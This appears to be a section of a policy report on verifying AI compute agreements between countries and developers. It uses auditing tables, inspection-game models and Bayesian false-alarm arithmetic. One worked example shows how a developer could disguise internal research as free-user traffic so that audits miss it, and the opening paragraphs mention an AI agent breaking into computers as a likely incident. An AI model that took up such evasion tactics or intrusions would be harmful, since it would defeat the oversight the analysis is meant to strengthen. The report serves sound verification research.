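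Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents rather than comprehensive rules on AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the kind of event Triolo has in mind, so even this modest exchange would need stronger domestic rules.

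An incident channel could give technical staff in both countries a reason to work together regularly, though it would not verify anything about compute. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

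## How accurate the combined evidence must be to deter cheating

Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents and may use at most 20 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D. It reports the paced allocation from Larsen and Dean's example: 20 percent for capabilities R&D, 51 for customers, 11 for misuse classifiers, 11 for research with little effect on capabilities, and 7 idle. But it actually uses 35 percent for capabilities R&D. Under Gan's square-root rule, the extra 150,000 chips would speed up its research by about 32 percent.

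### One developer, five records

A careless developer might take the extra chips from three places:

- 50,000 chips train a model in a building that the company says serves paying customers, and the log contains invented requests for them.
- 30,000 chips run experiments although the company declares them idle.
- 70,000 chips run coding agents for the company's own researchers, and the log records this as service to free users.

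A careful developer would keep all its training and experiments within the declared 20 percent and move only coding agents out of it. All 150,000 extra chips would then run agents for its researchers through accounts that look like free customer accounts.

The table shows what an auditor would find in each case. The margins of error are assumptions. Excluding cooling, a busy chip draws 800 watts and an idle one draws 200.

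| Record | Margin of error | Careless developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 2% | Matches | Matches |
| Use log | None, if re-runs are exact | Hours match, but invented requests fail a re-run | Matches, because the requests are real |
| Energy, whole fleet | 5% | 776 MW instead of 758, within the error | Matches |
| Energy, idle racks | 5% | 32 MW instead of 14, far outside the error | Matches |
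| Power signature | 1% false alarms | Training rhythm in a customer building | Looks like service to customers |
| Accounts | 5% | Invoices cover 14% fewer chips than the company declared for paying customers | Matches, because free users get no invoices |

The careless developer would probably be caught. About 5 percent of the computing in its log is invented, so a sample of 100 entries, drawn in proportion to compute, has a 99.6 percent chance of including some of it. The idle racks, the customer building and the invoices each give the auditor another reason to investigate. The energy total for the whole fleet does not help, because 30,000 extra busy chips add only 2 percent to it.

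The power signature helps only because this developer sets aside a building for customers. At a company that runs its compute as one pool, as Anthropic does, a power signature typical of training would not contradict anything the company had declared.

Nothing in the table exposes the careful developer, because the records fit an honest company with a popular free product as well as they fit one that uses 35 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D. The two companies differ only in who sent the requests and why, which an auditor could find out by reading transcripts, following the log's links from agents to the experiments they started, or talking to employees. An audit would have to include such checks to get close to the 6 percent error that Larsen and Dean hope for, because the 15-point gap is much larger than that.

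### When agreement between records is strong evidence

Matching records are strong evidence only if they would go wrong for different reasons. If three checks each have a 30 percent chance of missing a violation and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the operator controls software that all three checks rely on, and that all three then miss any violation. Otherwise, each check independently misses 12.5 percent of violations. Each check still misses 30 percent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the chance that all three miss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 percent. Adding more checks that rely on the same software could not bring it below 20 percent.

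The careful developer's log, power signature and accounts look right only if one accepts the claim that the free users are real. If that claim is false, all three are misleading.

The six methods that Baker and colleagues propose have less in common. A stolen chip key, for example, does not stop an employee from reporting a violation. But three of the methods (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) depend partly on people inside the project, so a small, loyal team could defeat all three at once. An auditor would therefore gain more from combining one of these with a technical check than from using all three.

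### A race between two players

How accurate the evidence must be depends on what a developer stands to gain and lose by cheating. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the developers choose only once, so the model can't show what happens when one developer watches another and responds.

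*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds monitoring to a model of a race between two countries. Each country can pause or advance, and the table lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from assumptions about what each country values. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth 4. A country that advances alone gets all of that control, and otherwise the countries split it equally. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that advances alone therefore gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

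Without monitoring, this is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, so both countries advance and each gets 1.0. With monitoring, a country that catches the other cheating can resume its own programme. It would want to, because resuming gives each country 1.0, while waiting would give it only 0.6.

Let q be the probability of catching a cheat in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) < 2.5, which means q > 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

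The general rule is

detection probability × loss from being caught > gain from getting away with it.

The gain from cheating undetected is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and the loss from being caught rather than getting away with it is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. Monitoring therefore needs only about a 32 percent chance (0.7 / 2.2) of catching a cheater to deter cheating. But this deters only a government that weighs its chances as the model assumes, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

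The same rule applies to a company. Suppose cheating produces research worth $1 billion, which the company keeps even if caught, and the penalty is $4 billion. The chance of detection must then exceed 25 percent to deter cheating. If the penalty is instead $1 million, the maximum fine under California's SB 53, even certain detection would not deter the company.

Verification can also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a verified agreement would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

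### The inspection game

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but a verifier chooses how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. Researchers began to study this problem for arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats it as an extension of ordinary statistical testing in which the party being tested can choose its behaviour to avoid detection.

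In the following made-up game, an inspection costs $5 million and always exposes a cheat. Catching one is worth $100 million to the verifier. The operator gains $1 billion by cheating and pays $4 billion if caught. Payoffs are in millions of dollars, with the verifier's listed first.

| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier inspects** | −5, 0 | 95, −3,000 |
| **Verifier does not inspect** | 0, 0 | 0, 1,000 |

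No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the operator always complies, the verifier saves money by not inspecting. The operator then gains by cheating, which gives the verifier a reason to inspect, and so on. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

- The operator is indifferent if the inspection rate is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25 percent.
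- The verifier is indifferent if the cheating rate is 5 / 100, or 5 percent.

If inspections exposed only 60 percent of cheats, the inspection rate would have to rise to 42 percent and the cheating rate would be 8 percent.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty to $8 billion would therefore halve the inspection rate to 12.5 percent and leave the cheating rate at 5 percent. People only partly follow this "paradox of penalties". According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), higher penalties do reduce inspections in laboratory experiments, but offenders respond to them more than the theory predicts.

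The verifier can avoid the paradox by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If the operator believes the verifier will inspect 26 percent of the time, it expects to lose $40 million by cheating, so it complies. The verifier then has to keep paying for inspections that find nothing. A law that fixes the schedule and budget would be more believable than a promise from an agency that needs to save money.

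The inspections also have to be unpredictable. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the theory to ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. The city's inspection rate was close to the model's, and the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. An AI company could similarly learn which jobs its auditor usually opens.

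An operator can also count an auditor's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the right random strategy, the operator complies as long as some inspections remain. An auditor who used up the year's visits by October would leave the operator free to cheat until January.

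### Detection before the gain is irreversible

An alarm is useful only if it comes while someone can still respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay in detection that an agreement can tolerate.

Avenhaus shows that adding an inspection during the year lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. In his example, the gain from cheating grows steadily until detection, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year catches everything. Without an earlier inspection, the penalty has to exceed the gain from a full year of cheating. One reliable inspection in the middle of the year halves the required penalty, because no one can cheat for more than six months. If the operator can't tell when the extra inspection takes place, a penalty of about 37 percent of the full-year gain is enough. These figures leave out false alarms.

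For AI, the time available to respond to cheating may shrink during an agreement. In Gan's example, the weaker country is six months behind when both pause. It would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it could no longer copy new advances from the leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later makes faster progress.

| Months into the pause | Months to catch up in secret | Detections needed per month | Still worth the cost? |
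|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

A rate of 0.032 detections per month means monitoring would take 31 months on average to expose a continuing violation, though it would have a 32 percent chance of doing so within 12 months. As the time to respond shrinks, the required rate rises, and so does the cost. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for more than about 0.056 detections per month, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme, that limit would fall to 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months.

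Preventing successful cheating takes much better monitoring than deterring it. To keep the chance of a successful secret project below 5 percent at the start of the pause, monitoring would need a rate of about 0.25 detections per month. That is nearly eight times the rate needed for deterrence and more than four times the rate either country would pay for.

The chance of catching the fictional developer could grow with each report. Suppose the auditor reads 30 customer transcripts every two weeks, chosen at random with odds proportional to the compute each used. About 29 percent of the computing that the careful developer records as customer service is really its own research, but the reviewers recognise only one such transcript in 400. The chance of catching the developer is about 2 percent per report, 25 percent after six months and 44 percent after a year. With Gan's payoffs, this would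 deter a developer that needed a year to gain a decisive lead, but not one that needed six months.

If the reviewers recognised one transcript in 100, the chance after six months would be 68 percent. All these figures assume that each transcript gives the reviewers an independent chance of recognising the deception. If the developer found a disguise that the reviewers could never recognise, reading more transcripts wouldn't help.

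Developers' secrecy adds another delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In this model, restraint is harder to sustain if each firm's internal progress stays hidden until it releases a product, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. An audit of research compute could shorten this delay by revealing extra effort before a product is released.

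### Why most alarms would be false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine. If v is the share of reports that contain a violation, q the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

probability that an alarm is genuine = vq / (vq + (1 − v)a).

Suppose 1 percent of reports hide a violation, and the audit flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of honest reports. Out of 1,000 reports, 10 hide a violation, and the audit flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 honest reports, so only about 15 percent of the flagged reports hide a violation.

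A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. The last column of the table gives the probability of a violation when two such checks with the same error rates both raise an alarm.

| Reports with a violation | Genuine, one alarm | Genuine, two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |

If an audit deters nearly everyone, most of its alarms will be false. Officials might conclude that it is useless and cut its budget, which would make cheating attractive again.

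False alarms also weaken deterrence. Avenhaus shows that full compliance is not an equilibrium if false alarms can occur and harm the verifier, and the verifier hasn't committed to inspecting. When everyone complies, every alarm is false, so the verifier would rather stop inspecting. Suppose the verifier's test detects 80 percent of violations, and catching one benefits the verifier ten times as much as a false alarm harms it. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the operator cheats about 0.6 percent of the time in equilibrium. Halving the false-alarm rate roughly halves the cheating.

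Between states, one false alarm could end an agreement. If monitoring had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be 84 percent. Gan's model avoids this problem by assuming every finding is true. Governments would need an intermediate step, such as an urgent inspection, between an alarm and a return to racing. That step would use up some of the time they have to respond.

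### Monitoring that exposes too much

More monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but a state may believe that revealing enough to prove its compliance would make it less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security trade-off. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020) as arguing that this trade-off is why arms control agreements are rare.

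Gan's model counts the money and other resources that monitoring takes, but not the harm from exposed secrets. In the model, deterring cheating at the start of the pause requires at least 0.032 detections per month, and the countries would accept at most 0.056. If the harm from exposed secrets were as large for each country as the cost of monitoring, the most they would accept would fall by half to 0.028, so no level of monitoring would both deter cheating and be acceptable to them.

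A verifier could try to learn more about compliance without learning more about anything else. Harack and colleagues propose installing single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked, which would work much like the sealed facility described earlier. They think rules on data centre computing can't be verified today, but that these measures could make them verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about rules for AI in weapons, which are more politically sensitive.

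Better monitoring can also change what competitors want to do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a leader can safely wait if reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy advanced AI for a long time. Monitoring that showed the rival close behind might make the leader less willing to wait.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which stopping is irreversible, and find that faster detection is not always better. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, because the firm that stops first gives up its position long before the other responds. When the firms have moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can leave neither wanting to stop first, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection makes stopping worthwhile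 again. If trust is low enough, both firms race however fast detection is.

### Which results depend on the assumed payoffs

Bayes' rule and the arithmetic of independent errors hold whatever the players want. The 32 percent threshold does not. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Changing only the value of control, and leaving everything else in the example as it is, gives these results:

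| Value of control (survival = 1) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 60% |

A government that expected advanced AI to decide who rules the world would therefore be much harder to deter than one that expected a commercial advantage. The required detection probability also depends on how risky a government believes advancing alone to be. It would fall from 32 to 12 percent if the government put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent instead of 20. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15 percent risk from racing and varies the winner's advantage from none to total.

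Higher risk doesn't always make an agreement easier. Gan also tries the more extreme risks from his simulation of AI development, in which racing from the start leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and after about six months the threat becomes believable. The agreement is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

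The results also depend on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his simulation, a weaker country that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends. If only the final result mattered, the weaker country would have little reason to cheat. A more equal rival would have more reason to cheat and would catch up sooner. If it were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in the example.

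At the other extreme, the firms may not want an agreement at all. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep racing if the risk of disaster is low enough compared with the profits from better technology. Perfect monitoring would then show that both were racing, but it would not deter them.
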